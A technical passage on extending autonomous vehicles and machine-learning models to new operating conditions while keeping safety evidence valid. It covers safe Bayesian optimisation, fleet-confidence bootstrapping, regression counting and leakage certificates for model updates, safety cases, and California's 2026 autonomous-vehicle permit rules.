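Sui and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, SafeOpt tests only safe settings and eventually finds one almost as good as the best it can safely reach. The proof assumes that the starting settings are safe, L is correct, the measurement noise is bounded, and there is a known limit B on the margin function's norm, which measures how complicated the function is.

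The researchers applied SafeOpt to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting can hurt the patient. A later version, StageOpt, first expands the safe set and then looks for the best setting. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) reports clinical experiments in which StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better stimulation pattern. A company that wants only a wider domain could stop after the first stage.

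### Enlarging a region of stability

A similar method can widen the range of states a controller can handle. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it brings the system back to its target, such as the tilts from which a drone can level itself. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017) start with a controller that is safe in a small region and enlarge that region as they learn how the system behaves.

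Engineers can use a Lyapunov function, which plays a role similar to energy. If every step from a state in a region lowers the function, the system moves towards its target and can't leave the region. For a drone, suppose the function is the size of the tilt. From the data so far, the engineers know that a tilt of up to 8 degrees shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.9 times its size at each step. At 10 degrees they have little data, and the factor could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1. Since a factor of 1.1 would make the tilt grow, the proven region ends at 8 degrees.

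The drone then practises at tilts inside the region. If the new data narrow the possible range of the factor to between 0.6 and 0.95 for tilts up to 10 degrees, the region grows to 10 degrees. The algorithm can also change the controller to make the region larger. Under the method's assumptions, the estimated region always lies inside the true one, so an error in the estimate may make the drone perform worse but doesn't make it unsafe. Berkenkamp informally describes the result as finding a nearly maximal stable region without ever leaving the safe set.

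Engineers have used safe-set methods on physical machines for about a decade. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor drone, starting from controller settings they knew to be safe. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists further uses in rotating drives, a pendulum, walking robots and car steering, the latest from 2024. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, extended the safety guarantee to measurements with occasional very large errors, but they tested it on a simulated robot arm.

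These projects mostly tune controllers, whose settings engineers can choose freely. The conditions in an ODD are harder to control. Engineers can test a car at exactly 38 km/h, but to test it in 2 millimetres of rain an hour, they have to wait for the weather or build a sprinkler system.

### When the bound is wrong

SafeOpt calculates its ranges as the predicted margin plus or minus β standard deviations, and the value of β that the proof requires depends on B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced that value with a convenient constant, usually 2. The guarantee no longer applies with such a constant, and in their simulations the true function sometimes fell outside the resulting ranges. The 2026 review also cites Wischnewski and colleagues, who reported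 safety violations in 2019 after choosing the wrong settings for their statistical model.

Engineers don't know B, so using the correct formula for β doesn't solve the problem. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) write in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that they know of no practical case in which anyone has derived B from realistic engineering knowledge. When they set B too low in simulations, the algorithm tried unsafe settings.

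Their alternative drops B and relies only on L and a limit E on the measurement error. It permits a setting x′ if

measured margin at x − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.

If E is 0.3 metres, the engineers in the speed example need to measure 4.3 metres at 38 km/h before they can go up to 42 km/h. This assumption is more practical because engineers can sometimes derive L from physics or a detailed simulation. The guarantee still fails if L is too low.

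The figure of 0.5 metres per km/h is too low for a vehicle that brakes after 0.3 seconds on a dry road with a friction of 0.7. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so an extra km/h adds 0.42 metres to the calculated stopping distance at 30 km/h but 0.56 metres at 42 km/h. If the margin at 38 km/h is exactly 4 metres, it will be 1.87 metres at 42 km/h, which is below the threshold. An engineer who estimated L from tests around 30 km/h would not discover this until the vehicle stopped too close to the dummy. With L at 0.6 metres, the limits would have been 36 km/h for the first step and, from a margin of 4 metres at 38 km/h, 41 km/h for the next, both of which would be safe.

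### Changes with no small steps

Light fades gradually at dusk, so the delivery company could halve its minimum from 2,000 lux to 1,000, then to 500, and reach about 1 lux after eleven halvings. But a small change in light can cause a large change in the camera's pictures. Once headlights and street lamps replace the sky as the main source of light, the pictures contain glare and hard shadows, and some pedestrians are visible only when they step into the beam. A value of L measured in the afternoon gives little information about these conditions.

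Other changes, such as Waymo's move to freeways, have no intermediate values. SafeOpt also requires a measure of distance between settings, and nobody has one for freeways and city streets. Even where distances exist, Sui and colleagues point out that an algorithm may never reach a safe region if unsafe settings separate it from the starting set. For example, an unsafe vibration that occurs only between 50 and 60 km/h would keep an algorithm that starts at lower speeds from ever trying 70.

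Developers can do some preparation before the system enters the new conditions. Sun treats widening an operational design domain (ODD) as a cycle in which developers train the vision system on artificially varied images and use the difficult cases they find to improve it. This helps only as far as the artificial variations resemble real ones.

### Supervised trials, shadow operation and small fleets

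If the company can't make the change small, it can gather evidence in ways that limit the harm the system could do. In a supervised trial, the vehicle drives in the new conditions with a human ready to take over. In shadow operation, the new software receives the sensor data and makes decisions, but a human or the approved software does the driving. The company can also run a small fleet without supervision, which exposes few people to the system.

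When a safety driver takes over during a supervised trial, nobody sees what the software would have done. If the driver brakes for a cyclist, for example, the software might have braked a moment later. The company can count every takeover as a failure, which makes the vehicle look worse than it is, or reconstruct what would have happened.

Shadow operation has the same difficulty whenever the software and the driver disagree. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how to judge a safety monitor's decisions from its logs. If a decision had no effect on what happened next, engineers can check it against later sensor data, for example by comparing another car's predicted path with the path it took. If the decision did change events, as when the monitor brakes, they have to simulate the alternative,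 including how other road users might have reacted, because a safe outcome doesn't show that the monitor needed to brake.

Salako and Muhammad would also label each decision with the conditions and software version, such as "urban, day, dry, 10–15 m/s, version 5.2". In an invented example, a log has 50,000 decisions in one such category, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If a log records only the total of four failures, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. Their method assumes that the judgements of right and wrong are correct, but a simulated alternative may itself be wrong.

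Shadow operation also exposes the software only to situations another driver gets into. A careful human slows down before a blind corner, so the logs contain no example of the new software arriving there too fast. The company will learn about such mistakes only when the software drives.

The company therefore eventually has to let the system operate before it has conclusive evidence. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, argue that this can be responsible if the company has done a feasible amount of testing, has sound engineering and a strong safety culture, and commits to strict monitoring of safety indicators after launch. Under their approach, the company accepts less confidence at launch in return for more feedback from the field. The approach does not specify how large the first fleet should be or how quickly it may grow.

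### Bootstrapping confidence from safe operation

Before launch, doubts about the evidence can matter more than the failure rate that the evidence supports. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of failure at 1 in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and that the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance of failure is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 1 in 1,000,

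an example that Strigini (2025) gave in a workshop talk. Safe operation reduces the doubt quickly, because a system that fails once in 100 missions has only a 5% chance of completing 300. After 300 clean missions, the chance of failure on the next one is about 1 in 18,000.

Early operation requires only enough confidence to cover a short period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for a new type of aircraft. Flight tests can't show that the whole fleet will operate safely for decades, but they may give enough confidence for the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. Experience from those months then provides evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

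Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast such a fleet may grow. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. Here the only belief is the probability P that the system has no dangerous faults. The result, written out as a formula, is:

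> If there is a probability P that a system has no dangerous faults, and it has completed T trips without an accident, then the probability that it completes another k × T trips without one is at least the smallest value of
>
> (P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P) × x)
>
> over all x between 0 and 1.

Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first T trips. The assessor doesn't know x, so the theorem uses the value that gives the lowest confidence.

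Suppose P is 90%, and a fleet has completed 10,000 trips without an accident. How confident can the company be about the next 50,000, so that k = 5? The worst case is x = 0.69, which corresponds to a faulty system that has an accident once in about 27,000 trips. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Before the first trip, the probability that the system is faulty is 10%.
2. A faulty system would have had a 69% chance of a clean record so far, so the probability that this one is faulty falls to 0.1 × 0.69/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69) = 7.1%.
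3. A faulty system has an 84% chance of at least one accident in the next 50,000 trips.
4. The risk of an accident is therefore 0.071 × 0.84 = 6%, and the confidence is 94%.

Any other accident rate gives a lower risk. A system that averaged one accident every 5,000 trips would probably have had an accident already, and a system that averaged one every million trips would probably not have any in the next 50,000.

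The table shows how large P must be for different levels of confidence.

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation (k) | P for 90% confidence | P for 95% | P for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If we want confidence that a system will run without failure for 100 times as long as it has so far, nearly all of that confidence has to come from what we believed before it started running, as Littlewood and Strigini found for ultra-high reliability. For shorter periods, the system's failure-free record contributes much more.

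A growing fleet uses up the permitted operation faster. In one example by Bishop and colleagues, k is 3, so one vehicle operating for a month without an accident justifies three more vehicle-months. Three vehicles operate in the second month, bringing the total to four vehicle-months, which justifies 12 more. Nine vehicles operate in the third month, bringing the total to 13, which justifies 39 more, or about 4.3 months for the nine vehicles.

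Sudden fleet growth shortens the horizon. If five vehicles operate safely for 24 months and k is 5, the company has confidence in another 600 vehicle-months, which is ten years for the same five vehicles. If it then adds ten vehicles a month, they will use up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months throughout.

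### What the calculation assumes

Bishop and colleagues think a high value of P, the probability that the system has no dangerous faults, is plausible for a simple safety monitor in a factory or mine, but not for the software of a car that drives on public roads. For such a car, the assessor can instead state a probability that accidents are rarer than some very low rate. In the example with one, three and nine vehicles, the assessor is 80% confident that the car has no more than one accident per 100 million km. Each vehicle drives 10,000 km a month, so at that rate the chance of an accident in 100 vehicle-months, or 1 million km, would be about 1%, which is small enough to ignore. For more driving than that, the company needs stronger evidence or a more detailed calculation.

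The theorem also assumes that trips are independent and that each has the same probability of an accident. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that doubt about independence can eventually undermine confidence even if no failures occur. A reliable system would be expected to produce a long record without failures, but so would an unreliable one whose trips all resemble each other.

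A single accident destroys all the confidence the method has built up, because it proves that the system is not free of dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an accident would be a serious warning. Even an acceptably safe car will have accidents after very long operation, so the company then needs a different method.

### Carrying confidence into new conditions

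The theorem also assumes that the accident probability stays the same, so neither the system nor the mix of conditions may change. Bishop and colleagues warn, for example, against using summer operation to predict winter safety. Widening a domain changes that mix, so the theorem is better suited to enlarging a fleet.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has a fault that shows only in the dark. The vehicle is equally likely to complete 10,000 daytime trips with or without this fault, so a clean daytime record doesn't change the probability that the fault exists. For night driving, the company has to start again with T = 0 and a new value of P.

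The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict, because evidence from slightly different conditions is less relevant but still has some value. They study cases where an assessor has reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones.

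*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much such a belief helps. In its example, a vehicle has operated in winter and the assessor wants to show that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in the claim. Another 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raise this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more from summer would. Further winter driving adds less and less confidence because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse.

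The delivery company is going from easier conditions to harder ones, so it can't make this argument from its daytime record. But it can make its night tests on a track harder than conditions on the street at night. Such tests count as evidence because, as Salako and colleagues explain, the overall failure rate weights each type of encounter by how common it is, so it rises if the tester replaces some easy encounters with hard ones.

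Suppose the vehicle fails once in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians in dark clothes and once in 200,000 with others. If pedestrians in dark clothes make up half the encounters on the track and 5% on the street, the failure rate is 5.3 in 100,000 on the track and 1 in 100,000 on the street. Any upper limit on the failure rate that the company shows on the track also holds on the street, provided that the vehicle fails equally often in each type of encounter in both places and the track includes every type that occurs on the street. If the track has no unlit cyclists, the vehicle could have a low failure rate there even if it would hit every unlit cyclist on the street.

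## Updating the model without losing earlier guarantees

Suppose a hospital has a model that reads chest scans from one make of scanner, and wants it to also read scans from a second make. The developers will usually have to train the model further on the new scans. This changes parameters that the model also uses for the old scans, so its answer to any old scan may change. The earlier tests and proofs apply only to the old parameters.

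Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during further training catastrophic forgetting, although the loss is often partial and easy to miss.

### Counting regressions

Suppose the old model reads 9,700 of 10,000 old-domain scans correctly. The new one fixes 150 of the 300 errors but misreads 100 scans that the old one read correctly. It therefore gets

9,700 + 150 − 100 = 9,750

scans right. Accuracy has risen from 97% to 97.5%, while 1% of the scans have regressed.

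*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) writes the change in accuracy as 100 × (G − L)/N percentage points, where G is the number of answers gained, L the number lost and N the number of cases. The two accuracy figures give only the difference between G and L, so any number of the new model's 250 errors, from none to all, could be regressions. To count the regressions, the developers have to run both versions on the same scans. They should also check which scans regressed. If 100 regressions all came from a group of 500 patients with pacemakers, the model would have become much worse for those patients.

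Some researchers divide the number of regressions by the total number of cases, as above. Others divide it by the number of cases the old model got right and call the result the negative flip rate. Here that rate is 100/9,700, or 1.03%. If the old model had got only 2,000 cases right, the same 100 regressions would give a rate of 5%.

Guessing can also make a model appear to have forgotten answers it never knew. Suppose two versions of a model each score 70% on questions with four options, and guess when they don't know the answer. Three guesses in four are wrong, so 30% wrong answers imply another 10% that are right by luck. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, assume that the new version fails the questions the old version guessed correctly at its overall error rate, so they subtract 10% × 30% = 3% from the measured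 regressions. This may be too little. If the new version doesn't know those answers either, it will guess wrong on three quarters of them, or 7.5% of all questions.

### Regression in recent language models

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared older and newer versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The older versions solved between 43 and 125 problems in one programming set, and each newer version failed 10 to 17 of those. In another set, the older versions solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the newer versions failed 17 to 40 of those. Every update therefore lost at least 8% of the solved problems in the first set and more than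 5% in the second.

Going back to an old version causes regressions too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 had a regression rate of 6.7%, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements. A company that reverts to an older model to save money therefore needs to test for regressions.

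Harmon and colleagues studied almost 30 combinations of models and further training on 12 benchmarks. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, less than earlier research had suggested. Training models to follow instructions caused the most forgetting in questions about culture and general knowledge, and models specialised in mathematics forgot more than those specialised in code. Larger models tended to forget less. Some of the loss came from models not giving their answers in a usable form. For example, a coding model might answer a question about a US president and then add program code, which made the answer hard to extract.

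### Keeping the old model

The simplest way to keep the old evidence valid is to leave the old model unchanged. The developers train a separate model for the new domain, and a router sends each case to the right model. If every scan file records the make of scanner, the router can be a one-line rule, and every scan from the old domain gets the same answer as before.

The hospital then has to maintain two models, and more after each extension. It also gives up the 150 corrections retraining would have made in the old domain.

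Routing is harder when an update's scope is defined by subject rather than by a field in a file. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) used a language model to send only in-scope questions to the updated model. Answers to questions it did not send there could not change. But it recognised only 63% to 77% of the in-scope questions, and the developers would have lost 10% to 25% of the intended change.

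Sheng and Lu tried a router that falls back to the old model when a regression looks likely. No single warning sign worked best for every task and update. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, the change in the answer's probability after the update was more often useful, but measuring it requires running both models.

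### Penalising regressions during training

Developers who want a single model can add a penalty to its training:

total loss = error on new cases + β × (difference between the old and new models' answers on old cases).

When β = 0, the method is ordinary retraining, and a very large β stops the model from changing its old answers. The method is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter version that requires the negative flip rate to stay at zero or below a chosen limit, but it relaxes this requirement into a training penalty. Developers therefore still have to test whether the model meets the limit.

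The penalty can also hold back learning. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with image classifiers that gain new categories. One way to protect the old categories is to train the model to separate the new ones from competing categories by a smaller margin, but it may then learn the new categories poorly.

### Limiting the parameters to a proven region

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate in advance how far the parameters may move. Take a tiny model that gives each scan the score

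w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and calls the scan abnormal if the score is above zero. An abnormal scan from the old domain has x₁ = x₂ = 1, so its score is 1. If each weight may move by up to 0.4, the lowest possible score is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, and the model still labels the scan correctly. Now suppose that training on new scans proposes w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −0.8. The method moves w₁ back to 2.4, the edge of the permitted range, and leaves w₂ alone.

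For a real network, software passes such ranges through every layer and searches for a large region in which enough old cases stay correct. The guarantee then holds for any training data and training method, because every update ends inside the region.

"Enough" may still leave room for many regressions. Suppose the calculation shows that 9,500 of the 10,000 old scans stay correct everywhere in the region. The old model got 9,700 right, so an update could break up to 200 of them, twice as many as the ordinary retraining above. A claim about future scans also needs an allowance for sampling error. If the developers check the finished region on 10,000 fresh scans, the allowance at 95% confidence is

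√(ln 20/(2 × 10,000)) ≈ 1.2 percentage points,

which lowers a certified accuracy of 95% to 93.8%.

In a small test on handwritten digits, training this way took 43 seconds instead of 16. The larger problem is that the region may leave little room to learn. When a digit classifier had to add new digits, its accuracy on the second task averaged only 20%. This rose to 73% when the developers had sample data from that task in advance and used it to decide which parameters to leave free. The calculated ranges also become looser in deep networks, which can effectively freeze the early layers. In their language-model experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restricted and retrained only a final linear layer on top of a frozen model. Each further extension has to stay inside all the earlier regions, which leaves less room to learn each time.

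### Reusing a proof

Developers who have proved something about the old model may not have to start the proof from scratch. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) distinguishes two problems. In the first, the network is unchanged but has to handle a larger set of inputs. In the second, its parameters have changed, and the input set may have grown too.

If the network is unchanged, part of an earlier safety proof can be reused for a larger input set. The proof records a range of possible values for each layer and shows that values within one layer's range always lead to values within the next layer's range, and that the final range is safe. If all inputs in the larger set still lead to values within the second layer's recorded range, the rest of the old proof applies.

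In their example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and the first two layers calculate

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂),
n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁),
n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),
n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃).

The check goes as follows:

1. In the old domain, n₁ and n₂ are each at most 3 and n₃ is at least 0. The recorded upper limit for n₄ is therefore 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12.
2. The domain grows, so that x₁ and x₂ may now be as high as 1.1. The limits for n₁ and n₂ rise to 3.1, and the limit for n₄ rises to 12.4. This is outside the recorded range, so the old proof doesn't yet apply.
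3. But n₁ is largest when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, and n₂ is largest in the opposite case, so they can't both reach 3.1. An exact calculation for these two layers gives a maximum of 6.2 for n₄.
4. Since 6.2 is below 12, the old proof covers everything after this point, however many layers follow.

When the parameters change, developers can check separately whether each updated layer still maps its old input range into its old output range. These checks can run in parallel. If the first layer fails its check, the developers may have to repeat the whole proof.

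Cheng and Yan tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera. Checking a larger input set took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original time, and checking a retrained network took 4.19% to 37.52%, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. They verified only the layers after the image-processing ones, so the proofs cover those layers' inputs, not camera images. The added inputs were also only slightly beyond the recorded limits. A second make of scanner could produce values much further outside them, which would make the old ranges less likely to hold.

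*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that reuses the search for a proof about an old network when verifying an updated one. Branch-and-bound tools split a problem into cases, and poor splits leave more cases to prove. IVAN saves the splits that worked for the old network, drops the ones that helped little, and starts from the remaining cases on the new network. It still proves every case again, so a poor choice of splits slows verification but can't produce a false proof.

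IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, it cut 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speedup. Most of these tests only rounded the networks' weights to fewer digits. When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast. At 10%, it was slower than verifying from scratch for four of the five networks. Retraining for a new domain could therefore change a network too much for the old splits to help.

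Reusing proofs may save little time, even when the network hasn't been retrained. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies templates, which are ranges of values inside a network that a tool has already proved safe. If a new problem leads to values inside a template, the tool can skip the remaining layers. If half of all problems match a template halfway through the network, this saves at most a quarter of the work, and making and searching the templates also takes time. Das and colleagues built a tool that decides where to use templates and when to skip them, but on average it was only 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

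### Declaring in advance what may change

Developers of large language models have no earlier proof to reuse, so Usama and Qadir propose a statistical check for them. Before training, the developer states which inputs the update may affect, and afterwards tests how often decisions have changed on other inputs. Regulators already accept some changes that developers plan in advance, and this check could provide evidence that an update stayed within the plan.

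Usama and Qadir call the stated region a declared change envelope. The rate of changed decisions outside it is the update's leakage:

leakage = probability that the old and new models decide differently, given that the input is outside the envelope.

Before seeing which decisions an update changes, the developer describes the inputs on which decisions may change, called the envelope, and publishes a hash of that description. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it would no longer match if someone edited the description. This stops the developer from choosing the envelope afterward to fit the changes. The developer also has to report the envelope's size, because an envelope that covered every input would have no leakage, meaning no changed decisions outside it.

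The test compares the two models' decisions, so it doesn't require knowing the right answers. The developer runs both versions on the same incoming questions, leaves out those inside the envelope, and keeps a score that starts at 1. Suppose the limit on leakage is 2%, and q is a guess at the true leakage. Each unchanged decision multiplies the score by (1 − q)/(1 − 0.02), and each changed one multiplies it by q/0.02. With q = 1%, an unchanged decision raises the score by about 1% and a changed one halves it. The test takes a weighted average of the scores for ten guesses from 0 to 1.8%, and the update passes if this average reaches 20.

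If the true leakage is 2% or more, the score doesn't rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore look at the score after every question and stop as soon as the update passes. An update with no leakage passes after 172 questions. In Usama and Qadir's simulations, a developer who instead recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence limit every five questions eventually passed 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly 2%.

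### How much updates leak

Usama and Qadir trained 256 variants of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using several training methods. Their main test was a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. The table shows the leakage for three updates to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, made with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The news update taught the models to label science and technology stories as business.

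| Update | Qwen | Qwen, anchored | Llama | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal questions | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| News filing rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Rounding errors account for little of this. Grouping the questions differently, without changing the models, altered 0.7% of Qwen's decisions and 0.9% of Llama's.

Accuracy alone would not have revealed the regressions from Qwen's medical update. The update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong. These figures imply that about 4.4% of decisions went from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. Another 2.2% changed from one wrong answer to another.

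The news update leaked so much partly because "business" was always option C in its training data. Outside news, more than 80% of the changed decisions switched to C, so the model had partly learned to prefer that letter. Shuffling the options reduced Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%.

Anchoring adds a penalty for departing from the old model's decisions on unlabelled questions, much like the distillation penalty above. These questions must have the same format as those the model will receive in use; general chat text barely helped. Other remedies lost more of the intended change. Reducing the update to a quarter of its strength lowered leakage to between 4.4% and 7.5%, but the share of science stories that moved to business rose by only 36 to 45 points instead of 83. Anchoring kept that change in full, though it reduced Qwen's small medical gain from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

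None of the ordinary LoRA updates passed the test, even with a limit of 5%. All six anchored updates passed after 200 to 1,750 questions, once Usama and Qadir had strengthened the anchoring where necessary. They used a more cautious version of the test that gives a limit for any leakage rate. Anchored updates to a third model, Mistral-7B, mostly failed.

### Limits of a leakage certificate

The certificate counts changed answers, whether they got better or worse. An update that corrects 100 answers outside the envelope therefore leaks as much as one that makes 100 correct answers there wrong. Inside the envelope, the developer still needs labelled tests to find out whether the update improved the answers.

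An update with low average leakage can still change almost all the answers in one group of questions. One anchored update, which taught Qwen 400 false facts, leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about 90% of the answers to related questions about other people and things. Usama and Qadir recommend a separate certificate for any group that matters. The result also holds only for the mix of questions in the test.

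Leakage can add up over several updates. Four ordinary updates in a row changed 19% of Qwen's decisions outside all four envelopes, and 41% of Llama's. With anchoring, the figures were 4.3% and 5.8%. If each update may leak up to 5%, the guaranteed limit on total leakage reaches 100% after 20 updates.

The method does not yet work for open-ended chat. Merely grouping the requests differently changed the substance of 21% of Qwen's replies and 11% of Llama's, as judged by another language model. No update passed at 5% or 10%.

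A certificate can carry an old reliability claim over to the new model, but only loosely. Outside the envelope, the new model can fail only where the old one failed or where the decision has changed, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + leakage.

If tests had shown that the old model fails on at most 3% of questions there, a leakage limit of 5% would guarantee that the new one fails on at most 8%. Preserving a failure rate near 1 in 100,000 would require leakage about that low too. To show this by the 3/n rule, the developer would need 300,000 comparisons with no changed decisions. Unlabelled questions are easy enough to collect for that many comparisons, but rounding errors alone changed 0.4% to 1.2% of decisions in the models that Usama and Qadir tested. The developer would therefore first need software that always gives the same answer to a question, whichever other questions it is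 processing.

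## Rules for approving a wider domain

Suppose a robotaxi company is allowed to carry passengers on one city's streets in dry weather, at up to 35 mph. It has retrained its driving software to handle rain and found few regressions on dry streets in testing. Before it can offer rides in the rain, it may have to convince a regulator that the vehicle is safe enough in those conditions.

### How a safety case is built

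Companies can set out their reasoning in a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its main parts, all of which apply to a given context:

- The context is the setting in which people will use the system, including its operational design domain (ODD).
- A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robotaxi detects pedestrians in time to stop".
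- Evidence includes test results, proofs and operating records.
- An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

The company starts with a broad claim, such as "the robotaxi is acceptably safe on dry city streets", and divides it into claims narrow enough to support directly. If it then adds rain of up to 4 millimetres an hour, it has to go through them again:

| Claim | Evidence for dry streets | After adding rain |
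|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi detects pedestrians in time | Tests of the detector | Repeat in rain |
| It can stop within the distance it can see | Braking proof for a dry road | Redo for a wet road and shorter visibility |
| It stops safely when it leaves its domain | Tests of stopping when rain starts | Repeat at the new limit |
| Remote staff answer emergency calls within 30 seconds | Call records | Check whether rain brings more calls |
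| Outsiders can't take control of it | Security tests | Keep, if the update didn't affect security |

An argument can fail even when its evidence is still correct. The company may have argued that its test encounters resemble those on the street. In rain, people hurry across the road and umbrellas hide their faces, so the resemblance is weaker. The old test results are still accurate, but they no longer support the claim.

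Lee and colleagues point out that developers often argue by comparison, for example that an AI system is no worse than the people it replaces. The comparison also has to change with the domain. Suppose human drivers crash twice per million miles on dry streets and three times in rain, while the robotaxi crashes 1.5 times on dry streets and four times in rain. If 10% of all driving is in rain, the overall rates per million miles are

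robotaxi: 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.75,
human drivers: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1.

The robotaxi is safer than human drivers on average, but more dangerous than they are in the conditions the company wants to add, such as rain. A separate safety claim for rain would show this.

A safety case may also need reopening when the domain hasn't changed. Many companies build products on a language model that another company maintains, and Lee and colleagues warn that the model may be updated without notice. The evidence then describes a model no longer in use. One remedy, which they take from Cârlan and colleagues, is to link the safety case's claims to measurements from operation. The robotaxi company could, for instance, track hard braking per 1,000 miles and review its claim about pedestrians if the figure rose above a set limit.

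### What needs approval in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. Companies start testing with a safety driver, move on to driverless testing, and only then apply to run a commercial service, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Article 3.8 of the rules, California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, lists the changes for which a company that already has a permit must apply again:

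- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- a top speed more than 15 mph above the one on the permit;
- a new geographic area;
- the removal of a restricted condition, such as rain or fog;
- a new make or model of vehicle;
- different days or hours of operation.

The company may not put any of these changes into service until the DMV approves them.

Under the speed rule, a company with a permit for 35 mph could go up to 50 mph without applying for approval, even though its vehicles' braking distance would roughly double. It could not then add another 15 mph without applying, because the rule measures each increase from the speed on the approved permit.

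New driving software is not on the list, so a company can retrain its model and send the new version to every vehicle on its approved streets without a new application, even though retraining can make the vehicles drive worse there in some situations. But the company must certify that it will make the updates needed for safety, and the DMV can suspend the permit immediately if a vehicle has autonomous functions that the application didn't disclose.

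### What 25,000 test miles can show

The rules set a minimum number of test miles on public roads:

| Vehicle | First permit | Wider domain |
|---|---|---|
| Light vehicle | 50,000 in each testing phase | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy commercial vehicle | 500,000 in each testing phase | 250,000 |

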